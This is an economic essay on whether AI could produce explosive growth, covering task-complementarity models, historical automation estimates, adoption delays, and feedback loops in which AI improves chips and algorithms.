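Suppose the economy needs many equally important tasks, people can do all of them, and AI can do a share *a*. Aghion, Jones and Jones treat AI similarly in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, as the latest step in automating production, which began at least 200 years ago. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. If σ is below 1, the tasks are complements, and beyond some point more of one is nearly useless without more of the others.

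If M AI workers share the tasks that AI can do, and H people share the rest, output is

Y = [a^(1/σ) × M^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−a)^(1/σ) × H^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

This leaves out buildings and equipment. When σ is 0.5, the formula becomes much simpler:

Y = 1 / (a²/M + (1−a)²/H)

With one unit of human labour, one unit of AI labour and half of all tasks open to AI, output is 1 / (0.25 + 0.25) = 2. Ten units of AI labour raise it to about 3.6, and a hundred units to just under 4. Output can never exceed 4, because people still have to do the other half of the tasks.

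| Share of tasks AI can do | 1 unit of AI labour | 10 units | 100 units | 1,000 units | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 3.6 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4 |
| 90% | 2 | 11 | 55 | 93 | 100 |
| 99% | 2 | 11 | 101 | 926 | 10,000 |
| 100% | 2 | 11 | 101 | 1,001 | unlimited |

The first column is the same in every row because people can help with the tasks that AI does. While AI workers make up less than a share a of the joint labour force, some people do those tasks too, and output equals the total number of workers, M + H. The formula applies once AI workers exceed that share and people do only the tasks that AI can't.

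Adding up workers can therefore give the right answer for years and then suddenly fail. Take again a workforce of 100 people and one AI worker, in which the number of people grows 1% a year and the number of AI workers grows 7.5x a year. If AI can do half of the tasks, output grows 7% in the first year, 46% in the second and 109% in the third. Output grows 22% in the fourth year and 4% in the fifth, although the number of AI workers is still growing 7.5x a year.

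More chips and more efficient inference increase M, the amount of AI labour, while a more capable model increases a, the share of tasks AI can do. With 100 units of AI labour and AI able to do half of all tasks, ten times as many AI workers would raise output by less than 1%. Increasing the share of tasks to 60% would raise output by 54%. Extra AI workers add much more when AI can do most tasks, and at 90% the same tenfold increase raises output by 67%.

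### How easily one task replaces another

*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) cites the falling share of income paid to computers as evidence that σ is below 1. A chip now has about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, and computers are everywhere. Yet the share of American business income paid to computers fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%. If computing could easily replace other inputs, its share should have risen as it became cheaper. Instead, its price fell faster than its use grew, as one would expect if tasks are complements.

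The exact value matters a lot. The table shows the most that unlimited AI labour can raise output if people do all the tasks at first and then move to the ones AI can't do.

| Share of tasks AI can do | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.7x | 4x | 10x |
| 75% | 7x | 16x | 102x |
| 90% | 27x | 100x | 2,150x |
| 95% | 72x | 400x | 21,700x |

Erdil and Besiroglu give the hundredfold increase in the middle column as an example of what partial automation could do. They take σ from estimates of how easily capital replaces labour in the American economy, which range from 0.45 to 0.87. Jones and Tonetti regard such estimates as an upper limit because, when labour becomes more expensive, companies also automate tasks that people used to do. This makes capital look like a better substitute for labour than it is for any fixed set of tasks. Jones and Tonetti therefore use σ = 0.3,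 which reduces the hundredfold increase to 27-fold.

Even a 27-fold increase would take more than twelve years at 30% growth a year. So a pessimistic value of σ doesn't rule out explosive growth if AI can do 90% of tasks, but delays could more easily prevent it.

### What the hundredfold increase assumes

The calculation assumes practically unlimited AI input on the automated tasks. Erdil and Besiroglu point out that if AI adds only nine times the existing input, output can rise at most tenfold, even with full automation. At σ = 0.5 and with 90% of tasks automated, reaching half of the hundredfold increase takes 81 AI workers per person, or about 14 billion for an American workforce of about 170 million.

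The chips shipped from 2025 to 2027 might run between 1.7 million and 440 million human-equivalent workers. If the AI labour force could keep growing 7.5x a year, it would reach 14 billion in roughly two to five years. The number of AI workers therefore limits output today, but this limit is easing faster than the others.

People also have to change jobs. If everyone stayed in their old tasks, unlimited AI on 90% of tasks would raise output tenfold. The other factor of ten comes from moving the whole workforce into the remaining 10% of tasks, so that each gets ten times as many people. Accountants would have to become nurses and electricians, and do the work as well as the people already in those jobs. If only half of the displaced workers managed this, output would rise 55-fold.

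Jones and Tonetti make a similar calculation that leaves these workers out. They assume AI becomes infinitely productive at all cognitive work, which they take to be half of what workers are paid for and a third of the economy. With σ = 0.3, output rises by only about 19% (they give 18%). If all the displaced workers moved into physical jobs and were equally productive there, output would rise by about 48%. That gain is still far less than the 2.7x in the table because the calculation includes equipment, which doesn't expand. Infinite productivity in software alone, which is about 2% of the economy, would raise output by less than 1%.

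These small numbers are good estimates of the immediate gain but not of the gain after twenty years. They are correct only if AI leaves everything else unchanged, which nobody expects. Some cognitive workers design machines and plan factories, so infinitely productive cognitive work should eventually make physical work more productive too.

### What past automation contributed

Jones and Tonetti studied American businesses from 1950 to 2023 to see how quickly automation has raised growth so far. Official statistics don't record which tasks machines do, so they had ChatGPT's Deep Research tool list about 150 tasks that each industry has always needed and that people could in principle do, and judge which were automated in each year. They call this measurement "heroic". By this measure, machines did 33% of business tasks in 1950 and 81% in 2023.

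A company automates a task when a machine becomes as cheap as a person, so the switch itself does not raise productivity. The gain comes later, because machines keep improving and people hardly do. In estimates for the whole business sector, machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people at the tasks each performed. At that rate, a machine that costs as much as a person when the company buys it will do the work for about half the cost of a person 20 years later.

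Total factor productivity, the part of output that more capital and more labour don't explain, grew 1.2% a year over the period. Machines earned about 35% of income, so their faster improvement contributed 0.35 × 3.6, or roughly 1.3 points a year. Everything else contributed about −0.1 points. If companies had stopped automating new tasks in 1950 but machines had kept improving, the economy would have lost at least 87% of this productivity growth. Machines would still have done only the same third of all tasks, and the tasks left to people would have limited output.

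The estimate depends heavily on ChatGPT's judgement. If automation was actually half as fast as ChatGPT judged, the lower bound on the machines' advantage falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1. The estimate depends less on σ. With σ at 0.1 instead of 0.3, stopping automation in 1950 would have reduced productivity growth by at least 57%.

### Why growth might accelerate slowly

Jones and Tonetti then use these estimates to simulate the future, in a model where automation also speeds up research. In their draft of March 2026, which they marked as preliminary, they consider two rates of progress. (Jones and Tonetti issued a newer version in November.)

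If machines keep improving at the rate of the whole business sector, growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075. Income per person in 2060 is 13% higher than it would be without acceleration. It makes almost no difference for the next 75 years whether AI can eventually do every task or 3% of tasks will always need people.

In the March simulation, if all machines improve as fast as those in the computer industry, growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Unless some tasks always need people, income becomes infinite before 2060, which means the model stops being usable. The simulation starts with growth of 4.2% a year, about twice the historical American rate, so these dates are too early unless growth has already doubled. The May slides for *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) show growth reaching 13% in a revised version of this scenario.

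In both simulations, growth accelerates slowly because the last tasks take so long to automate. Erdil and Besiroglu reach the opposite conclusion, that growth is modest for decades and then explosive, by assuming that AI automates a constant 1% of all tasks each year. At σ = 0.5 and with plenty of AI workers, moving from 50% to 51% of tasks automated raises output by 4%, from 90% to 91% by 23%, and from 95% to 96% by 56%.

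Jones and Tonetti, however, measured a steady historical pace of automation. The automated share of tasks was 33% in 1950, 55% in 1975, 72% in 2000 and 81% in 2023. It rose by about 0.9 percentage points a year in the first period, 0.7 in the second and 0.4 in the third, but the fraction of remaining human tasks automated each year was nearly constant, at 1.6% to 1.9%. If AI only continued this pattern, halving the remaining 19% would take about 40 years, and growth would never explode, since each halving raises output by the same factor. Growth does speed up in the model, but only because a richer economy does more research and so gradually automates faster.

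The crucial question is whether AI will automate the remaining tasks one by one, as earlier machines did, or many at once. A model trained on one kind of office work can often do other kinds, whereas a combine harvester can only harvest. This is a good reason to expect faster automation than in the past, at least for work done on a computer. Historical data can't confirm or refute this prediction because they include very little of this technology.

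In *AI与我们的经济未来* (2026), a Chinese translation of a journal article, Jones expects AI to change the economy profoundly over several decades. Growth could exceed 5% a year, Jones says, if AI automates nearly all the remaining tasks. Jones finished the article before discussing a job with Anthropic, and has worked there since the end of June, on leave from Stanford.

### Robots, energy and land

If AI could do all cognitive work but no physical work, people would still do about half of the work that workers are now paid for. The first row of the AI labour table shows this case, where output cannot rise above 4 however many chips there are. Raising output further takes robots that are good enough and cheap enough to replace people in kitchens, hospitals and building sites.

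Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) predicts such robots by around 2030 and growth of at least 30% a year by 2040. It argues that robots' software can already learn about as well as people and mainly needs more compute and data, and that the remaining hardware problems are ordinary engineering. Jones and Tonetti, by contrast, expect people to keep some jobs for at least several decades. Their examples include rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class and helping a patient with dementia through a confused night.

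The evidence for 2030 is thin. Bayesian Investor relies partly on METR's finding that AI systems complete longer and longer tasks, and assumes that the trend carries over to physical work. But METR measures software tasks, which an AI can attempt a thousand times in an afternoon without breaking anything. Jones cites self-driving cars as a warning, since they are still spreading more than 20 years after the 2005 robot car race held by the American defence agency DARPA. Yet driving is a single task on marked roads with published rules.

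But the same objection would have sounded reasonable about programming a few years ago. If general-purpose robots arrive, Bayesian Investor is right that σ would matter much less, because people would no longer be the bottleneck. Energy and other physical inputs would limit growth instead.

Erdil and Besiroglu estimate how far those limits are. The Earth receives about a thousand times as much solar power as the world economy uses. Cities and other built-up land cover about 1.5 million of the 100 million square kilometres of habitable land. They conclude that output could grow about a hundredfold even if every unit of output kept needing as much energy and land as it does now, and that this leaves room for explosive growth if the transition to full automation takes 20 years or less. (A hundredfold increase over 20 years is 26% a year, slightly below their threshold of 30%. It would have to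 happen in about 17 and a half years.)

These figures show how large the economy could become, but are little help in estimating how fast it could grow. Somebody has to build the solar panels, cables and factories. The closest precedent that Erdil and Besiroglu offer is China, which sustained growth of around 10% a year and reached 15% in its best years. Explosive growth requires 30% every year, twice China's peak. Erdil and Besiroglu think that AI workers could help to build capital faster, which is plausible once the AI workers have robots. Until then, building power plants requires human electricians, who are also needed for other work.

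### Slow adoption

Even a technology that works can take decades to affect output. The first commercial power station opened in 1882, but electricity didn't overtake steam as the main source of power in the American economy until 1920, according to Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* The microprocessor appeared in 1971, but companies sold only 20 million personal computers in 1990.

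Factories had to change before they got the full benefit of electricity. In a steam-powered factory, belts carried power from the engine to the machines. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) explains that replacing the belts with wires and motors saved some energy by itself. It also let owners arrange production more flexibly, which raised productivity further but required new factory designs.

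Slow adoption can spread a very large gain over so many years that annual growth is unremarkable. Electricity took 38 years to overtake steam. If AI took that long to raise output fourfold, growth from AI would be 3.7% a year. A hundredfold increase over the same period would still be 13% a year, so slow adoption alone can't make AI unimportant if it can do 90% of the work.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly but human and organisational change to set the pace of AI's effects. They give the example of medicine, where AI may well find new drugs faster, but clinical trials take years because of regulation and safety risks. If discovery takes four years and trials take eight, making discovery instantaneous shortens the wait for a new drug only from twelve years to eight, and adding more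 AI chemists would not shorten it further.

Kapoor and colleagues also ask whether computer simulations could replace part of the testing and whether regulators could work differently. Both changes would be worth far more once AI had sped up discovery. They see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended tasks. If they are right, benchmarks overstate the share of tasks that AI can do, because a benchmark needs checkable answers.

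AI may well spread faster than electricity did, because it needs no new wiring in the customer's building, an AI agent can use the same software and email as the employee it replaces, and AI can help a company to reorganise. But a company that lets AI make decisions still has to settle who is responsible for them, and it may have to keep people in charge for legal reasons. Erdil and Besiroglu give the example of laws that would require human supervision of AI in courtrooms and hospitals, and add that people may also have to supervise AI systems they can't trust. If a quarter of all tasks stayed with people for such reasons and σ were about a third, output could rise only eightfold, and Erdil and Besiroglu accept that this could well prevent explosive growth.

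### Whether money would remove the bottlenecks

Automating human work becomes more profitable as that work becomes scarcer relative to everything else. In the example with 100 units of AI labour, where AI can do half of all tasks, one more AI worker adds 0.0004 to output and one more person adds 3.9. If workers earn what they add, people receive 99% of all income. An inventor who found a way to automate the tasks people still do could become extremely rich.

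*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) raises this point against Jones and Tonetti. In their model, new ideas improve machines across all tasks at once, and nobody can direct research towards the tasks that hold the economy back. In reality, strong incentives would push research towards those tasks. Coey also suggests adding digital workers to the model as a separate input that investment can increase, which could relieve the shortage of human labour.

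Digital workers would help only with the tasks they can do. As in the example, adding more of them to the automated half of the economy has almost no effect on output, so their contribution depends on how productive they are in the other half. Directed research is the stronger objection, because it would speed up automation as the remaining tasks became more valuable, which is roughly what explosive growth requires.

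However, companies have always had an incentive to automate expensive work first, and Jones and Tonetti assume in their accounting that they did. The historical pace of automation, just under 2% of the remaining tasks a year, therefore already reflects this incentive. For AI to do much better, the rewards have to be larger than before, or research has to respond to them more strongly. Both seem likely, since redirecting a general-purpose system to a new task costs less than designing a new machine. No one knows how much faster this makes automation.

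Money also works better on some bottlenecks than on others. It can pay for robots, power plants and retraining, though these also take time. It can't do much about a patient who wants a human nurse, or a law that requires a human judge. Laws can change when enough money is at stake, though sometimes slowly. From the 1780s, England banned the export of its new machines and the emigration of skilled workers. Erdil and Besiroglu recount that smugglers got both out of the country, and that the government had repealed the bans by the 1840s.

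Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, expect an explosion in AI capabilities but consider economic growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They list five conditions that would all have to hold for such growth. First, AI would have to automate work quickly across the whole economy. Second, people would have to keep spending heavily on what AI automates, instead of on human contact, messy physical jobs or scarce land. Third, somebody would have to buy the additional output and invest in producing it. Fourth, AI-driven cyberattacks must not destroy much of the gain. Fifth, AI would have to speed up research enormously.

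Their more reasonable baseline is growth of 4% to 5% a year, which would double output in about 15 years. Moll and Imas have also bet that American output per person will grow by less than 15% in every year through 2033. That is a fairly safe bet even for someone who expects explosive growth eventually, because most of the growth in this kind of model comes when AI takes over the last few tasks.

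## When AI workers improve chips and algorithms

Human engineers and researchers have done most of the work behind better chips and algorithms. If AI workers take over this work, the growth rate of the AI labour force will depend on its own size. Better algorithms let the same chips run more AI workers, who can then look for still better algorithms.

Cunningham and colleagues point out that progress could slow even if AI did all the research, because each improvement may be harder to find than the last. A machine able to design better machines therefore wouldn't necessarily set off an "intelligence explosion", although the mathematician I. J. Good concluded in 1965 that it "unquestionably" would.

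### Three loops and their delays

Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes a feedback loop for each driver. In the software loop, AI workers improve algorithms, data and training methods. In the chip technology loop, they take on the research of companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML (which makes the machines that print circuits), so each new chip performs better. In the chip production loop, AI and robots build and run the chip factories and everything that supplies them.

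| Loop | Main delay | Chance that it accelerates by itself | Room for growth in effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About three months to train a new model | 50% | 10^12 |
| Chip technology | Months to adapt factories, then many months to make the chips | 65% | 10^6 |
| Chip production | Years to build factories | 80% | 10^5 |

The probabilities are rough judgements about what would happen once AI does all the work in a loop. They leave out regulation, war and anything else people might do to slow AI down.

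Forethought expects AI to take over the software loop first, then chip research, then chip production. Software comes first because the research happens entirely on computers and AI developers can collect training data from their own staff. Chip research comes later because much of its knowledge passes from one specialist to another and its experiments take place in the physical world. Chip production comes last because it needs advanced robots.

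Better software also improves every chip in use, while a better chip design improves only chips sold later. Suppose a design doubles performance per chip and all new chips use it. If sales of computing capacity would otherwise grow 2.5x a year, total capacity after a year is 60% higher than it would have been. If sales would otherwise be flat, total capacity is 37% higher.

### When a loop accelerates

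Whether a loop speeds up depends on the returns to research, r, which is the number of times a technology doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Cumulative effort includes all past work, and 200 people working for a year add twice as much to it as 100 people do.

Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips, and r is 1. Once cumulative research has doubled, algorithms are twice as efficient and the chips can run twice as many AI researchers. Doubling cumulative research again requires twice as much work, but twice as many researchers are doing it, so it takes just as long. If r is above 1, the number of researchers grows faster than the work required, so each doubling is faster than the last. If r is below 1, each doubling is slower.

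The human population once grew in a similar accelerating loop, according to *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025). More people came up with more ideas about farming, and better farming fed more people. From the year 0, successive doublings took about 1,100, 660, 140, 60 and 40 years. Growth has slowed since then, mainly because people have fewer children, so a loop can weaken long before it reaches a physical limit.

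In the simplest model, each doubling of the technology takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. The table applies this formula to a case where the first doubling would take six months. The last column assumes that a new model is ready every three months and that better algorithms help research only after the next model is ready.

| Returns to research (r) | Length of the tenth doubling | Time to a thousandfold gain | The same with a new model every three months |
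|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 5,800 years | 9,000 years | 9,000 years |
| 0.8 | 29 months | 12 years | 13 years |
| 1.0 | 6 months | 5 years | 6 years |
| 1.2 | 2 months | 3 years | 4 years |
| 2.0 | 8 days | 1.7 years | 2.5 years |
| 3.6 | 2 days | 1.3 years | 2 years |

This range of r is realistic. Davidson and Houlden, cited by Davidson and colleagues, estimate r for software at 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. A thousandfold gain could therefore take two years, or it could take longer than recorded history.

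Without delays, the equations predict infinite growth within a finite time whenever r is above 1. Any fixed delay rules this out, because the research done in the next three months depends on models that already exist. Growth still accelerates with a delay, and at r = 1.2 the delay adds only about a year to the time needed for a thousandfold gain.

The delay may also shrink. Better algorithms let a developer train an equally good model in less time, although the developer may prefer to use the same time to train a better one. Forethought adds that some improvements made after pretraining, such as fine-tuning, take only days or weeks.

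### How high the returns have been

Researchers estimate r by comparing how fast a technology improved with how fast research effort grew. For software, Davidson and colleagues collect estimates of 0.8 for chess programs, 1.1 for linear programming (a planning method), 1.4 for image recognition and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. These figures measure only efficiency. Better algorithms also make models more capable, which raises r, while limited compute for experiments lowers it. After these adjustments, the estimate is 1.2, which is close enough to 1 that a 50% chance of acceleration seems fair.

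Chip research is usually cited as an example of ideas getting harder to find. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom et al., 2020) found that doubling the number of transistors on a chip every two years had come to require more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Even so, these figures imply very high returns to research in the chip technology loop. Over about 43 years, research effort doubled a little over four times while the number of transistors doubled about 21 times, so r, the number of transistor doublings per doubling of research effort, is about 5.

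Davidson and colleagues also start with an r of about 5, then adjust it. If human thinking makes up 60% of the inputs to chip research and AI takes over only that part, r falls to 3. A better chip runs more AI workers and also trains better ones, which might double r to 6. They lower r to about 4 because the easiest discoveries are gone, and then somewhat further because experts think current chipmaking methods are approaching their limits.

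Their 65% chance looks low for a technology with an r of almost 4, but most of the historical data come from decades when manufacturers could shrink transistors much faster than they can now. The historical r of 5 may therefore be a poor predictor of the next ten years of research.

Chip production doesn't depend on new ideas. Twice as many robots can build twice as many factories, so r is at least 1 unless raw materials become scarce. Any improvement in the robots raises r further. Erdil and Besiroglu's growth model relies on the same argument.

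When loops run together, their returns add up. If r were 0.6 for software and 0.5 for chip technology, neither loop would accelerate alone, but together they would, because their combined r would be 1.1. Davidson and colleagues estimate a 75% chance of acceleration for software and chip technology together, and a 90% chance for all three loops.

If the loops were independent, the chance that at least one of the first two accelerates by itself would already be 82.5%. The lower figure makes sense because the loops can all fail for the same reason, such as extra intelligence not helping much with research.

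### How far the loops could go

Of the three estimates in Forethought's table, the room for software to improve is the least certain. It assumes that the first AI as good as the best human experts will take 10^29 operations to train. A person learns with about 10^24 operations, so software could become at least 10^5 times more efficient. The remaining factor of 10^7 in the estimate is a guess about how far algorithms could exceed the brain's efficiency.

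Forethought expects chip technology to improve a hundredfold with current methods and a millionfold if chips approach Landauer's limit on energy efficiency. Chip production could grow by a factor of 10^5 using energy captured on Earth, and by another factor of 10^9 using all the sun's energy.

*GATE* sets a lower ceiling for hardware, 2 × 10^38 operations a year. This is what the most efficient conventional chips could do with 1% of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. It is about 300 million times what the world's AI chips could do at the end of 2025, if each H100-equivalent performs 10^15 operations per second. Forethought's figures for chip technology and production together give a larger increase, 100 billion times, mainly because they include chips that nobody yet knows how to make.

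A ceiling can slow progress long before anyone reaches it. In *GATE*, the growth rate is proportional to the share of the distance to the ceiling that remains, measured in powers of ten. If the ceiling for software is 10^12 times today's efficiency, the first thousandfold gain uses up three of the twelve powers, so growth is a quarter lower than it would be without a ceiling. In one of Forethought's scenarios, the software loop slows after roughly this much progress, and further acceleration has to wait for chip technology and production.

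### A loop that is only partly automated

These estimates assume that AI does all the research, but today it does only some. Two papers from the autumn of 2026 use recent data to test whether the software loop could already sustain itself.

Tadepalli applies the task model from the previous section to AI research and keeps the numbers of chips and human researchers fixed. Progress then accelerates only if efficiency grows fast enough to supply more and more AI researchers and AI takes over the remaining human tasks fast enough that people don't hold up the rest. Efficiency gains alone leave an enormous number of AI researchers waiting for humans to finish their tasks, while capability gains alone spread the same number of AI researchers over more tasks.

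The returns for efficiency are the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of AI developers' research staff. Efficiency has been growing about 2.5x a year and research staff about 2.4x. In natural logarithms, the ratio is 0.92 / 0.86 = 1.07, barely above the threshold.

Tadepalli uses METR's time horizon to measure capability. This horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and the lengths of METR's 96 tasks suggest that each doubling automates about 60% of the research work that still needs people. Better software accounts for 46% of the growth in time horizons, and the rest comes from compute, which is fixed in this model. These figures give capability returns of 3.45.

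These inputs imply that better software alone would automate about 69% of the remaining human research work every year. By Jones and Tonetti's measure, American businesses have automated less than 2% of their remaining tasks a year. AI research is probably easier to automate than nursing or plumbing, but such a large difference is a reason to doubt the 69% estimate. METR chose tasks that it could time and score, and the lengths of those tasks may not reflect how AI researchers spend their working time.

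Still, an error here may not change the result. Even at the low end of Tadepalli's range for how task lengths are distributed, the capability returns would be about 1.4, and efficiency is the more likely bottleneck.

Tadepalli then repeated the calculation 200,000 times with inputs drawn at random from plausible ranges. The efficiency condition held in 56% of the simulations, the capability condition in 85%, and both in 49%. Tadepalli warns against reading the 49% as a probability, since it depends on the chosen ranges. Knowing how fast efficiency improves would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than knowing all the other inputs.

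The efficiency figure combines four estimates that differ widely. If we use only the efficiency gain in running open models, 3.2x a year, the returns rise to 1.36. The lowest estimate, about 1.1x a year, counts only training improvements that don't depend on larger training runs, and gives returns of 0.1. It covers pretraining up to 2023, while our calculation requires the efficiency of running models, so it is a poor match even though it may seem the right choice when the number of chips is fixed.

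### What better models have added to research

Cunningham and colleagues describe a loop in which better algorithms make models more capable, more capable models add to research effort, and research produces better algorithms. The loop sustains itself if a doubling of algorithmic efficiency leads, through these steps, to at least one more doubling.

The Epoch Capabilities Index measures AI capability, and doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's score. Algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year, so the returns to research are about 1, meaning that doubling research inputs roughly doubles efficiency. For AI progress to sustain itself, the extra 4.5 points therefore have to double research effort, so each point has to increase it by around 15%. For comparison, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7.

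Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual gain from a survey in which Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them four times as productive. When Anthropic released its first coding agent in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown any gain. Anthropic's models have improved by 16 points since then, which makes a fourfold gain equal to 9% per point. At that rate, doubling efficiency would increase research effort only about 1.5 times, so the loop isn't self-sustaining. The engineers would have had to become about 12 times as productive to meet the threshold.

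Even 9% is probably too high. People tend to overestimate how much AI helps them, and their work is only one input to research. In METR's survey, technical workers reported gains of 1.4x to 2x, which would be 2% to 4% per point.

However, 9% is an average over a period in which AI became much more useful. If the first eight points made engineers 1.5 times as productive and the next eight raised this to four times, each of the later points raised productivity by 13%. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. We can't tell from this figure how small the share was at the start, but the trend is consistent with the paper's view that the loop is getting stronger.

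The threshold is uncertain too. Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithms improve 3x a year. If they improve 10x a year, as Anson Ho guesses, the returns to research would roughly double and the threshold would fall to about 7%, so the loop would already be self-sustaining at 9%. As in Tadepalli's model, the result depends mostly on a growth rate that outsiders can't measure well.

The papers also define research effort differently. Tadepalli counts staff, while Cunningham and colleagues also count the chips used for experiments, which raises the growth of research effort from 2.4x to about 3x a year. Using the higher growth rate would lower Tadepalli's efficiency returns from 1.07 to 0.84.

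A gain of 9% per point is compatible with Forethought's 50% chance. The 9% applies to a period when people still did much of the research, so better models affected only part of the work. Forethought's estimate applies once AI does all the research, when doubling efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers.

An acceleration could also be temporary. Suppose training consists of two processes that each use half of the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process ten times as efficient cuts total compute by 45%, but even infinite efficiency would cut the total by only 50%. Further progress would then depend on the other process. Cunningham and colleagues expect temporary accelerations like this, especially in work that is easy to check, such as making programs run faster. AI could then become very good at improving algorithms without becoming much better at most other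 jobs.

### Experiments need chips

If more thinking can't replace experiments, a million AI researchers on a fixed number of chips would mostly wait for results.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* examines how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek responded as compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages between 2014 and 2024. The paper's first calculation finds that they used far more compute per researcher, with an elasticity of substitution of about 2.6. At that elasticity, compute and researchers replace each other easily, and acceleration requires only that r is above 1.

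In a second calculation, the paper counts experiments close to the size of the largest models instead of counting operations. Those models grew so quickly that each such experiment became more expensive, even though computing became cheaper. This calculation gives an elasticity of about zero, meaning that researchers can hardly replace compute. A software loop could then accelerate only if proportional improvements became easier to find as algorithms advanced. But if they did, a constant number of human researchers would be enough for an explosion, which the paper considers fairly implausible.

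Both estimates are weak evidence because they come from only 27 observations, each for one company in one year. Pricing computing differently lowers the first estimate to 0.89, which would make computing and researchers complements.

The second estimate has a worse problem. For lack of data, the paper assumes that every company always used a third as much compute for research as for training its models. The number of large experiments each company could run is one of the two inputs the calculation compares, but under this assumption it never changes. An Epoch AI estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite suggests that OpenAI's experiments in 2024 used about nine times as much compute as its final training runs.

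The disagreement is about how well small experiments predict large ones. If researchers can learn what they need from experiments a thousandth of the size, they can run a thousand times as many. A fixed advantage like this speeds up research, but to remove the bottleneck, AI researchers would have to keep getting better at learning from small experiments. The Muon optimiser worked in large models after succeeding in small ones, but the Transformer's advantage was hard to see at small scale.

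### Too many researchers at once

Adding researchers speeds up progress only if they can divide the work. A second identical factory doubles output, but a second research team that repeats the first team's work discovers nothing new. Most growth models allow for some duplication, but they still assume that enough researchers could make progress arbitrarily fast.

In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) argues that there is a limit at any given time to how much parallel work can speed up research. Many steps in an experiment have to wait for earlier ones, so more chips allow more experiments but don't make each one finish sooner. Researchers also have to learn from one another's results and avoid repeating one another's work. The limit rises as people or AI systems develop better ways to coordinate, such as Anthropic's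 agent teams.

Suppose the number of AI researchers quadruples every year, but better coordination only doubles the number who can work usefully at the same time. Once the number of researchers exceeds that limit, useful research effort doubles each year instead of quadrupling. Progress can still accelerate if the limit rises faster than the technology improves, though it will accelerate more slowly than the usual models predict. If the limit rises too slowly, automation may make growth faster without making it keep accelerating.

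A limit on parallel work weakens the case for acceleration. Even if r is estimated to be above 1, the estimate comes from years in which research staff doubled or tripled each year, and it may not hold when their number grows a hundredfold. If r is below 1, the limit only slows progress further, so it doesn't weaken the case against acceleration.

AI researchers should be easier to coordinate than human ones, because a new copy can start with everything its colleagues know. Trammell expects a large one-time gain from this. But copies of a model tend to share the same blind spots, so a thousand of them may try fewer different ideas than a thousand people would.

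Trammell suggests giving ever larger groups of agents the same problem for a fixed time and observing when extra agents stop helping. Hardly anyone has studied this, so it is unclear whether the limit would matter after two doublings of the AI labour force or after ten.

### Loops that run through factories

If the software loop is too weak, AI progress can still accelerate through chips, but the acceleration then has to pass through the physical economy. *GATE* models this path. Its equation for hardware is

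growth rate of H = θ × H^(−φ) × (research spending)^λ

H is the computing capacity that a dollar buys, and θ, φ and λ are constants. Software follows the same equation with its own constants. The equation has the same form as Whitfill and colleagues' equation for algorithms, with φ in place of β. When H doubles, spending must rise by a factor of 2^(φ/λ) to keep the growth rate constant, so the returns to research are λ/φ.

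In *GATE*, the input to research is money, so AI speeds up research by making the economy richer rather than by having AI workers write better algorithms. This feedback is slower than the software loop because the economy has to produce the additional output before anyone can invest it.

*GATE* also makes chips more expensive when their number grows quickly. If an economy adds capacity equal to a fraction x of the existing stock in a year, the average price of the new capacity rises by a factor of

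((1 + a × x)^χ − 1) / (χ × a × x)

The constant a sets how strong the effect is, and χ sets how quickly it worsens. *GATE* considers values of χ above 2. With χ = 3 and a = 1, chosen here as an illustration, adding 30% to the stock multiplies the price by 1.3, adding 100% multiplies it by 2.3, and adding 300% multiplies it by 7.

These values would be too pessimistic for 2025. The world's stock of AI computing capacity tripled that year, which under these values should have made computing capacity more than four times as expensive, but performance per dollar improved. At the time, chipmakers could still take over production capacity from other products. Rising chip rents in 2026 suggest that this is becoming harder, so past prices probably understate the cost of growing even faster.

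In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026), Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek give a general condition for loops that strengthen one another, which Cunningham and colleagues adopt. Suppose 1% better algorithms raise the yearly amount of new algorithmic progress by 0.7% and the yearly production of chips by 0.4%. Suppose also that 1% more chips raise chip production by 0.7% and algorithmic progress by 0.4%. Neither technology can sustain an acceleration alone, because 0.7 is below 1. But if both improve by 1%, both kinds of yearly progress rise by 1.1%, and growth speeds up. (In general, one arranges these percentages in a matrix, and growth accelerates if its largest eigenvalue is above 1.)

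A company can be part of such a loop long before AI changes the whole economy. Better models bring in revenue, which pays for chips that help produce better models. Cunningham and colleagues consider it obvious that this is already happening, although investors still provide much of the money.

Chip factories are the slowest part to expand. *GATE* cites construction times of 1.6 to 2.2 years. Some obstacles to construction, such as local opposition, would remain even with more AI workers. According to figures from *The Economist* that Cunningham and colleagues cite, developers cancelled at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026 because of such opposition.

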